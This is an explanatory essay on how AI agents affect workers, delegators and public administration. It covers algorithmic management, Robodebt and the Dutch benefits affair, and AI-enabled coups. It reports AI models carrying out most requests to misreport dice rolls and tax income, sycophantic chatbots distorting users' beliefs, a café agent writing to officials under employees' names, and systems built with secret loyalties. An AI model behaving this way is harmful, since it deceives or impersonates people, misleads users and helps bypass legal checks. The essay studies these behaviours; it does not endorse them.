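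In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 5% of job applicants ended their AI interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and another 7% of interviews had technical problems. Applicants found the AI's conversation less natural than a human interviewer's, but about as comfortable. In the first experiment by Aka and colleagues, on a recruitment platform, 1,108 of 4,323 invited applicants completed an AI interview. These interviews took 30 to 40 minutes, so many people may have objected to the length rather than the AI.

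The 78% who chose an AI interviewer also knew that a person would decide whether to hire them, so their choice is weak evidence of how many would want an AI to make that decision. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) surveyed 1,919 people about hypothetical employers that gave AI more or less authority over hiring. Participants who thought an employer had the right to decide this way were less inclined to withdraw their application (a correlation of −0.46). Participants reported only what they intended to do. About three-quarters said an AI had evaluated them before, so people with less experience might answer differently.

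People may also be more willing to talk to an AI than to do what it asks. Jabarian and Henkel cite a 2025 study by Choi and others which found that AI agents were less effective than people at collecting debts by phone. Job applicants want their interview to go well, whereas debtors have to give up money. A supervisor's requests are often more like a debt collector's, such as asking someone to stay late or take an unpopular shift.

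### Workarounds, gaming and collective action

Workers who dislike an instruction sometimes pretend to follow it instead of refusing openly. Kellogg and colleagues describe a telecommunications company whose software recommended which customers its sales staff should approach. The staff could not see the reasons for the recommendations, which often conflicted with their own judgement. They earned commission, so following bad advice would have cost them money. They pretended to comply, and the company eventually dismissed many of them.

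Other workers learned how the software worked and used it to their advantage. Uber drivers logged off to avoid long trips. Some Airbnb hosts discovered that the platform penalised them for declining short stays, so they set filters that prevented guests from requesting short stays. Freelancers offered to work for free in return for a good rating. These deals helped inflate ratings across the online labour markets, which made the ratings less useful to clients.

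An employer may mistake compliance for consent. The crew at the chain followed their schedule when somebody was checking, and Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study of warehouse workers who undermined their performance measures while appearing to obey. If a report shows that 95% of staff followed the software's instructions, that might mostly mean they knew what the software recorded.

Resistance can improve the work as well as disrupt it. In one study that Kellogg and colleagues reviewed, fashion buyers adjusted an algorithm's recommendations to fit their professional experience. They may have been correcting its mistakes or defending old habits. An employer could find out which by comparing sales from the original and adjusted recommendations, but it would first have to let the buyers depart from the algorithm openly.

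AI agents would probably change these tactics. A fixed rule is easy to exploit once someone works it out and tells the others. An agent that changes its plans could respond to a workaround within days, but workers could also try to persuade it. Those who argue well might then get better shifts than their shyer colleagues.

Workers can find it hard to act together when software gives each of them different tasks, rewards and penalties, and they may not know one another. Kellogg and colleagues describe how some workers used online forums to compare their treatment. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, could not rate the people who hired them, so researchers and organisers built a separate site, Turkopticon, where workers could. Food couriers in Europe and Uber drivers in several countries organised protests or strikes. Employers have also pushed back. One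 warehouse banned personal devices from the floor, which also stopped staff from recording their conditions.

People's opposition often depends more on who sets the rules than on the software. Wikipedia volunteers also work under considerable algorithmic control, but they experience it differently because the rules reflect their community's shared values. UPS drivers won some influence over the rules through their union. The company could still record every delay, but it agreed to tell drivers when it was tracking them and not to discipline anyone on the basis of data alone.

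## How do agents change the judgement and conduct of the people they advise or act for?

The UPS drivers who won limits on tracking knew that the software served their employer, but an agent can also change the behaviour of the person it serves. People may ask an agent to do something they would not do themselves, an effect often called moral distance. The agent may persuade them of something they did not believe, or they may come to rely on it for judgements they used to make alone. Sometimes a principal intends this influence, as when a company tells an agent to sell its products. It can also come from training that rewards a model for pleasing its users, or from how people instruct an agent.

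### Asking an agent to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a die-rolling task to test moral distance in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In their first study, 597 Americans watched ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which were worth 35 cents if reported honestly. Reporting ten sixes would have earned 60 cents.

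Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest left the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| Who reported, and how participants gave instructions | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Participants reported the rolls themselves | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| Program, with a rule for each possible roll | Every rule matched the roll | About 75% |
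| Program, trained on one of three sets of example reports | Choosing the accurate set | About 50% |
| Program, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | Choosing the accuracy end of the dial | About 15% |

A participant who wanted to cheat by writing rules had to tell the program to report, for example, a six after a roll of one. With the dial, she could ask for profit and leave the details to the program. In a second study, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they were honest at almost the same rates as participants in the first study.

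The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have seemed honest about 14% of the time. Some may have thought a middle setting was a fair compromise. But the differences between the methods remained when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead, and relabelling the ends of the dial changed little. The fall from 95% to 75% surprised the researchers. An ambiguous dial can't explain it, because those participants wrote each false rule themselves.

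Nobody encouraged these participants to cheat, but the arrangement made cheating easier because they did not have to ask for it explicitly. Businesses often give agents similarly broad goals, as Andon Labs did when it told Luna to open a store and make a profit. The lab objected when its café agent wrote to officials under employees' names, but a less scrupulous business could avoid asking how an agent met its goal.

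Delegation could make people less generous long before AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people could choose a human agent to decide how much of their money to give away. They tended to pick the agents who gave least, and donations fell. In a similar experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher, delegation did little harm to fairness when people could punish unfair decisions, partly because the human agents feared punishment and chose more fairly. Fining an AI agent would achieve nothing, so any punishment would have to fall on the person or organisation it acts for.

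### Would the agent refuse?

A human agent can also refuse a dishonest request. To compare people with AI models, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 participants to write instructions in ordinary language for both. By their own account, participants asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and they did not clearly request more cheating from the AI than from people. The researchers then paid 975 other people to follow the instructions.

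A repeat of the experiment used a task that resembled paying tax. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. They asked AI agents to declare 83% of their income and human agents to declare 85%.

Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. AI models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 79%.

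Warnings reduced compliance with dishonest requests, but their wording and position mattered. A general reminder about fairness and integrity led GPT-4 to refuse most requests, but the other three models still usually complied. In the die-roll task, the only warning that worked well on all four models came at the end of the participant's own instructions and forbade misreporting a roll under any circumstances. An employer can't easily write such a specific warning for every lie that someone might request.

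Developers have since replaced all four models, so these rates may be out of date, but their cause may have outlasted the models. Köbis and colleagues suspect that the newer models they tested ignored more warnings because developers had trained them harder to please users. If so, that training removed an obstacle to a lie the participant intended.

AI agents could also increase cheating by making delegation easier and therefore more common. Suppose people send 100 dishonest requests to human assistants, who carry out 40. If people instead send 200 to AI agents, which carry out 120, the number of dishonest acts triples. But written instructions to an AI agent may leave more evidence than a spoken request to a colleague, which could deter some people.

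In both tasks, 74% of participants said they would rather do the work themselves next time. Köbis and colleagues therefore recommend that people always have the option not to delegate. They also advise against controls, such as the dial, that make it easy for people to claim not to know what the agent will do.

### When delegation helps people cooperate

In other experiments, people behaved better when they acted through an agent. Fernández Domingos and colleagues used a game in which six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player can put zero, two or four units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left, but if it falls short, there is a 90% chance that they all lose everything. The group just reaches the target if everyone contributes two units per round, but a player who contributes less keeps more money as long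 as others make up the difference.

When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each player chose a program to play for them, 13 of 15 groups reached it, and when players set up their own programs, 7 of 8 did. With so few groups, a gap this large in favour of delegation would appear about one time in six even if delegation made no difference. The programs were much simpler than today's AI agents.

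The researchers' explanation is that delegation commits people to a plan. A player might stop contributing out of anger when somebody else gives nothing, but a program carries on as instructed. Planning ahead may matter more than the program. De Melo and others found that people bargained more fairly through programmed agents, but also when they simply stated in advance what they would do in every situation.

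*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and finds evidence that delegation can encourage both cooperation and selfishness. They note that individual gains in the common-fund game were very unequal, which may explain why most participants said afterwards they would prefer to play for themselves.

Modern language models can help people cooperate too. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, where each colour was worth a different amount to each player. Participants could use an AI adviser that suggested trades in one game, a coach that commented on trades they had thought of in another, and a delegate that traded for them in a third.

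Groups made significantly larger total gains only when they had access to the AI delegate, but 44% of participants liked the adviser best and only 19% the delegate. The AI proposed better trades than people did in all three games, but participants with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored its suggestions. Players who were not using the delegate also gained 21.6% more when others used it, because they received better offers. This benefit might not carry over to real negotiations, where an agent's principal may want it to exploit the other side.

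The rewards in these games help explain why delegation sometimes improves conduct and sometimes makes it worse. A good trade in the chip game benefited both sides, whereas participants in the die-roll task could earn more only by lying.

People may also behave worse towards someone else's agent than towards a person. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a study in which 3,552 people played games of trust and bargaining. They were less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew the other player was a language model. A supplier who negotiates through an agent may therefore get a worse deal than if she had negotiated herself. She could avoid this by concealing that the agent is an AI, but that would deceive the buyer.

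### An AI against champion debaters

An agent can also influence people through argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people recruited online rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI or a human persuader without telling them which it was. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political.

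The human persuaders had strong incentives and, in some cases, long preparation. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

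| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI's main advantage was speed. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

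Groups of persuaders who made more factual claims generally changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether they thought their partner had made things up. The study did not vary the number of claims separately from the length and speed of messages, so it's uncertain whether the claims themselves caused the persuasion.

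In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, whose firm had worked for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion experiments, 2,782 participants rated the policies again. The AI's effect on their ratings had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, its participants received another £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

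The researchers told the models to persuade people, so this influence was intended. A company or campaign could give the same instruction.

### Would it work on a manager?

Participants in these experiments were paid for their attention. The AI wrote nearly 1,800 words in a typical six-turn conversation, but a busy manager might read only the first few lines. If the AI's advantage depends on how much information it delivers, it could lose much of that advantage in an office where people don't read long messages.

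The effects fade, but this would protect a manager less than it protects a voter. A change of opinion about immigration affects an election only if it lasts until polling day, but a manager convinced by an agent's case for a supplier may sign the contract that afternoon. The agent could also raise the matter again the next day. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last, and Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing this.

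Expertise may help people resist an AI's persuasion, though the evidence is weak. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed participants and 5.4 among better informed ones. But these were members of the public, and a purchasing specialist would know far more about her suppliers than most people know about any policy. She could also check the agent's claims against the company's records, if she had time.

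Participants did not know the people trying to persuade them, but a manager may have worked with her colleagues for years. A trusted colleague who disagrees with the agent might be more convincing to her than a champion debater she has never met. The amount at stake could also matter. The AI raised more money than professional fundraisers when people were giving away part of a £1 bonus, but in a debt collection study that Jabarian and Henkel cite, AI agents collected less by phone than people did.

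Most workplace agents probably aren't instructed to change anyone's mind, but an employer, vendor or public agency could add such an instruction without telling the user. A benefits office, for example, could instruct its agent to steer claimants towards the cheapest form of help. Even without such an instruction, an agent that needs approval for its plan may persuade the approver, because it usually writes the explanation she reads.

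AI persuasion can also improve people's judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, an effect that lasted at least two months. In a 2026 study by Luettgau and others, talking to an AI increased political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. But Costello and others reported in 2026 that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Whether people end up better informed therefore depends heavily on the AI's instructions and how accurate its claims are.

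### Relying on a chatbot for personal decisions

People can also defer to an AI that wasn't instructed to persuade them. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) asks whether people are starting to use language models instead of deliberating themselves, and calls the evidence uneven. Some of the most extensive data come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations from December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service.

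Under one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could wrongly tell her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife against her own values, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her real view.

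Transcripts rarely reveal what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation could disempower the person. They compare this to a doctor's control over a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about their own health, which harms the patient only if the doctor misuses it. High potential in a conversation therefore does not mean that harm was observed.

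Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health. The rate was below 1% in software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of all conversations.

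In some of the severe cases, the AI confirmed users' beliefs that a conspiracy was targeting them. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story. Some users asked the AI to write romantic messages for them word for word, and it also told them how many hours to wait before sending each one.

Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. Signs of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the AI came back and wrote, "it wasn't me". These rates may be too low, because someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never return to say so.

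Classifier errors could also make the rates too high. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their figures as precise.

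Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, whose models took part in the conversations and rated them. The company has an interest in low figures, and outsiders cannot check the figures against the transcripts. However, the researchers published many unflattering findings. They also published their rating instructions so that other developers could run the same analysis.

The study also examined a different dataset of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over that period, particularly after May 2025. It also rose within the most personal subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot explain the whole rise. But people who rate conversations are not typical users. If better models gave them fewer technical mistakes to complain about, emotional conversations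 would make up a larger share of the ratings even if nobody had become more reliant.

### Why people like these conversations

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. They gave well below-average ratings when they showed signs of having acted against their values, often by expressing regret. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

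These ratings matter because developers use people's preferences to train AI models. They often build a preference model to predict which of several answers people would like best, then reward the AI for producing such answers. If people like hearing that they are right, this can teach the AI to flatter them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of these preference models favours disempowering answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit such answers, generated 32 answers to each and had the model choose the best. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the generated answers overall. This suggests that training for approval does little to prevent disempowering answers, but it does not show that such training causes them.

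Users also play a large part. In conversations where the AI made moral judgements for people, they had nearly always asked for them and rarely disagreed. Some may want somebody else to decide. A chatbot makes this easy because people can consult it at any hour without having to do anything in return.

These were consumer chats, so they are only indirect evidence about agents at work. The low rate in software development suggests that much technical work carries little risk of this kind. But managers also make personal judgements, such as whether an employee deserves a warning. An agent given only a manager's account of a quarrel may agree with her. Sharma and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and others in which people who had talked to a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair a conflict. A company that chose its agents by staff satisfaction might select the ones that agreed with staff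 most.

Relying on AI can still be sensible. Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowerment only if a person needs it to understand the world or act on their values, so a driver who can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered. AI advice has also improved people's judgement on some tasks, as in Green and Chen's lending experiment. The evidence of benefit is weaker for personal advice. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials, by Kirk and others and by Luettgau and others, that found no clear long-term improvement in well-being.

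One proposed remedy is to train models on how people fare in the long run instead of how satisfied they feel at the end of a conversation. An employer choosing an agent could apply the same idea by asking managers to rate its advice again three months after acting on it.

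## What changes when public authorities decide through agents?

A job applicant who dislikes one firm's AI interviewer can apply to another firm, but someone claiming a state benefit has only one government to claim it from, and that government can also fine or imprison her. So when a public authority uses an agent, it matters a great deal who can change the outcome of a case and who can refuse to carry out an order.

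### From the counter to the computer

An official has discretion when the law lets her decide something, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that the everyday choices of welfare workers, police officers and other "street-level bureaucrats" in effect become public policy.

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how computers took much of this discretion away from Dutch officials. The officers who awarded student grants once knew many of the students and judged each case individually. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

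Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. By the early 1980s, officers were still formally responsible for each grant, but they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. A 1986 law set out the assessment in such detail that staff only had to type in the information from students' forms. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. Once students began to enter their own data, the office started to become a system-level bureaucracy, whose staff design and run the software, answer questions and deal with complaints. An official looked at an individual case only if the student objected.

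Traffic fines changed in a similar way. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign was missing. Under the new system, cameras recorded most speeding and a computer sent out fixed fines. The law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

In Bovens and Zouridis' account, discretion in both cases moved to the people who designed the systems, who had to define vague terms and decide which databases to link. For example, the designers of the student grant system had to turn the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and a court later rejected their interpretation. When a designer misreads a rule, the error affects every client rather than only those of a single officer. Bovens and Zouridis thought this design work was so close to lawmaking that parliament should be able to check it.

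This account is based on two large offices that applied detailed rules to thousands of similar cases. It leaves open whether anything similar would happen in teaching, nursing or ordinary policing, where the rules leave much more to individual judgement.

### Do agents give discretion back?

Conventional software works best with laws that have an "if/then" structure. A law that tells officials to weigh several interests is much harder to program. AI agents are less limited in this way because they can work with ordinary language. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that leading models can already reason about statutes with some reliability, without anyone translating the text into code.

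An agent could therefore consider facts that a speed camera does not record. If a driver sent in a photograph of a post with its sign missing, the agent could check the council's repair records and prepare the case for an official. If the law let the official cancel the fine, she would regain some of the discretion that officials lost in 1990. If the agent cancelled fines itself, the discretion would lie in its model and instructions instead.

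Suppose the law lets a benefits office waive a debt in cases of "exceptional hardship", and a minister wants fewer waivers. If human caseworkers made the decisions, he would have to persuade hundreds of people, some of whom would ignore him or tell a newspaper. Adding one sentence to an agent's instructions might reduce waivers by the next morning. The vendor could also change what counts as hardship by updating the model, even if no official had asked for it.

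The people who write an agent's instructions may have less control than the designers Bovens and Zouridis described. A decision tree treats identical data the same way, but an agent might be more generous to the widow who writes the more moving letter. This would bring back some of the arbitrariness of the old grants office, but there would be no officer to question about it.

A public agency could find out who has discretion by rerunning old cases with different caseworkers and different instructions for the agent. If the results depend on the caseworker, the caseworkers still have discretion. If they change with the instructions but hardly at all with the caseworker, whoever writes the instructions has it.

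### Robodebt

Neither of the two best-known failures of automated welfare administration involved an autonomous AI agent. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched data and did simple arithmetic. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, a statistical model helped choose which files staff examined, but people applied the rule that caused most of the harm. Both cases are still useful because they show how long a public authority can keep applying a wrong rule after people have noticed the error.

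Australian welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight. Robodebt took each person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly reports. If the figures differed, it automatically raised a debt, as Information Age explains.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six. The averaging method would spread her earnings across the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. Since she had correctly reported no income while on benefits, the calculation would show A$1,000 of undeclared income for each of those fortnights, and a debt.

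The Department of Human Services developed the Robodebt proposal, and the social services minister put it forward as a budget measure in 2015, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Raising debts under the scheme broke Australia's Social Security Act. The royal commission heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal (The New Daily, 2023).

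Other people saw the error too. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that oversight bodies held several inquiries and that a tribunal repeatedly struck down debts based on income averaging. But the department kept using the method for everyone else. Some recipients never responded to the letters they received because of disability, disadvantage or distress.

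The published totals differ because they count different things. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. Mortgage Business reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, and The New Daily reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims in 2020.

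### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. For years it read the law to mean that a parent who could not account for part of the cost had no right to any allowance. A mother who had received €10,000 but could not prove that she had paid €500 of her own share might have to return all of it. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this reading until October 2019.

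From 2013, the authority also used a risk model to select applications for checking. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that staff who checked an application did not learn why the model had flagged it. They could not tell whether there was a good reason for suspicion or whether the model had flagged the application only because the applicant was not Dutch.

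In 2017, a legal adviser inside the tax authority warned that it had acted wrongly and should compensate a group of parents, and the National Ombudsman publicly criticised the authority. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020 as *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), and the government resigned the following month.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits affair |
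|---|---|---|
| Who set the rule | The Department of Human Services and the social services minister | Parliament passed the law, the tax authority read it strictly and the highest administrative court agreed |
| Who could see the error | Recipients with payslips, officials who had legal advice, oversight bodies and tribunal members | Parents, the authority's own legal adviser and the ombudsman |
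| Who could stop it for everyone | The department, ministers and the Federal Court | The tax authority, ministers, parliament and the Council of State |
| People affected | 526,000 received debt notices | Tens of thousands of parents |
| Time before it stopped | More than four years, from July 2015 to November 2019 | Until October 2019, under a law that dated from 2005 |

In both affairs, most of the people who could see the error had no power to stop it, and those with that power did not use it even after warnings. Letting someone who had noticed the error suspend the rule would have helped more than better detection. Bovens and Zouridis had recommended a similar safeguard in 2002, a hardship clause that would let citizens raise circumstances the software ignored. The Dutch parliament added one to the benefits law in 2020.

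An AI agent might have asked the Australian recipients for their payslips before raising a debt, but it might also have written more persuasive letters and collected the money faster. The same department that ignored the legal advice would have given the agent its instructions.

### What governments have announced and what agents do

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a computer-generated woman called Diella as his minister for public procurement. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant on the government's website for public services. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported Rama's promise that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and noted that the government had given no details about human oversight.

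The government delegated much less to Diella than it had promised. Rama also said that it was not delegating final decisions to Diella, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* says that Diella will not have sole charge of procurement. In October 2026, a headline in Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj* (2026) said that the use of AI in public procurement would begin "within autumn", but an undated notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, gives a target of autumn the following year. On either date, the economy minister was describing something that had not yet begun. In the meantime, Diella has acted as a spokesperson, presenting a procurement reform in a video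 message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

Rama argued for an AI minister on the grounds that Albania is "a country of cousins", where fair dealing is difficult because everybody knows somebody. But the people who build and instruct the software still have such ties. El País reports that anti-corruption prosecutors put the director and deputy director of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest, in a case that includes accusations of rigging public tenders. These are allegations, but they show why an official's ability to change an agent's instructions deserves as much scrutiny as the agent's decisions. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition politician, warned that AI could become a black box that centralises power if the system around it lacks integrity.

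In June 2025, the American agency that runs Medicare announced a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), to start in six states in January 2026. It covers the traditional public programme, not the private plans sold by insurers such as UnitedHealth. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators, before Medicare agrees to pay. Under the published terms, a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment, and the technology companies earn a share of the spending they prevent.

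WISeR leaves the right to refuse with a person, but that person works under a contract that rewards refusals. The software's real authority will depend on how often clinicians reject its suggestions and whether their employers object when they do. Neither can be known from the terms of the trial, but the terms do show that a government can hand part of a public decision to a private company and its software together.

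Some plans are much broader. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a Washington Post report from February 2025 in which an unnamed American official said of the cost-cutting office then associated with Elon Musk, "The end goal is replacing the human workforce with machines." They also cite a Guardian report from March 2025 that Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, would announce that AI should replace some of civil servants' work. Neither statement mentions an agent that decides individual cases.

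### The case for agents in public offices

The old Dutch grants office, which paid a girl less because she could sew, is a good argument for automation. A program would have applied that rule only if somebody had written it down where others could find it. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000) on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules supplied by specialists. It found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when these systems supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred when the systems supported only part of it, because civil servants then relied on them too heavily. An agency that automates part of a decision and leaves the rest to an official could thus do worse than one that automates all of it.

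Speed also matters to people waiting for money. If an agent assembled the evidence for a disability claim in an hour, the claimant might be paid in days instead of months. Without an agent, many people would wait a long time for a tired official to decide.

Agents could also be easier to audit. An inspector can give an agent the same file 100 times and change only the claimant's nationality, whereas an official would remember the case. A test like this on the Dutch risk model could have revealed the effect of a foreign passport within days. An agent's instructions are in ordinary language, so a judge or member of parliament could read them more easily than computer code. They would still need the test results, because the instructions do not determine exactly what the agent does.

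Robodebt shows the limits of these advantages. It was fast and consistent, and anyone who knew that it divided by 26 could work out what was wrong. An authority benefits from being able to audit its decisions only if it acts on what it finds. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, similarly said in remarks reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) that no reform of the public service could rule out another Robodebt unless ministers wanted it to, because they set the culture that officials work in.

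### Officials who can say no

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that rulers have always depended on other people's cooperation. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to guard buildings, police to arrest opponents and officials to keep payments going. Any of them may refuse, delay or warn the public. If AI systems could do this work and would obey whoever was in charge, the president would need far fewer willing people.

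Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could openly make AI staff loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Someone who builds the systems could give them a secret loyalty that persists when other people use them. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Only the first requires an order that an official might have refused. Beyond coups, replacing human labour with AI more generally could also weaken people's influence over the state.

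Replacing many officials with copies of one AI agent could make a plot less likely to be exposed. Suppose a plot needs the help of 20 officials, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will do so. If 20 copies of an agent with the same 5% chance replace them, and all the copies respond in the same way, the chance is only 5%.

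Real officials do not decide independently, so the first figure is too high. They watch their colleagues, fear for their jobs and often comply. Robodebt lasted for more than four years although officials had legal advice against it, and the Dutch adviser's warning changed little at the time. But both welfare schemes looked like ordinary administration, so they cannot show how reliable officials would be in a coup. People may be more willing to refuse an order to arrest the opposition than an order to send out debt letters.

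Refusal can also be undemocratic. An elected government needs civil servants to carry out lawful policies, including ones they dislike, and citizens who voted for those policies could reasonably complain if civil servants refused. If agents obeyed lawful orders more reliably than people do, they would strengthen democratic control in such cases.

Current AI systems are far from making rulers independent of their staff. Diella awards no contracts by itself, and a general who wanted to occupy a parliament would still need soldiers. The argument assumes that AI will be able to do most of the work of officials and security forces, and that governments will replace these people instead of adding agents alongside them. But a government should decide what its agents may refuse to do before it depends on them, because a ruler who already benefits from their obedience has little reason to let them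 refuse.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in government should refuse to break the law even if the people they serve tell them to. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". The proposal concerns future agents that can do anything an expert can do at a computer, because the researchers regard today's agents as too unreliable to be the main concern.

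In one example, a prison warden wants to punish a prisoner for insulting a guard. The warden forges a doctor's note to stop the daily medicine the prisoner needs to save his eyesight, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. Under American law, the prisoner could sue the warden personally for violating his constitutional rights, and the state would probably pay the damages.

Now suppose an AI agent runs the prison and forges the note. The prisoner could have sued a human warden but cannot sue the agent, because the relevant statute applies only to a "person". Since no warden is liable, the state has nothing to pay on a warden's behalf. The prisoner also has no claim against the medical staff, who believed the note, or against the state itself, which in the example is immune from being sued directly. The example assumes a state with unusually strong immunity, and a legislature could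 close the gap by making the state liable for its agents. But compensation would not restore the prisoner's sight, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues want the agent to refuse to forge the note.

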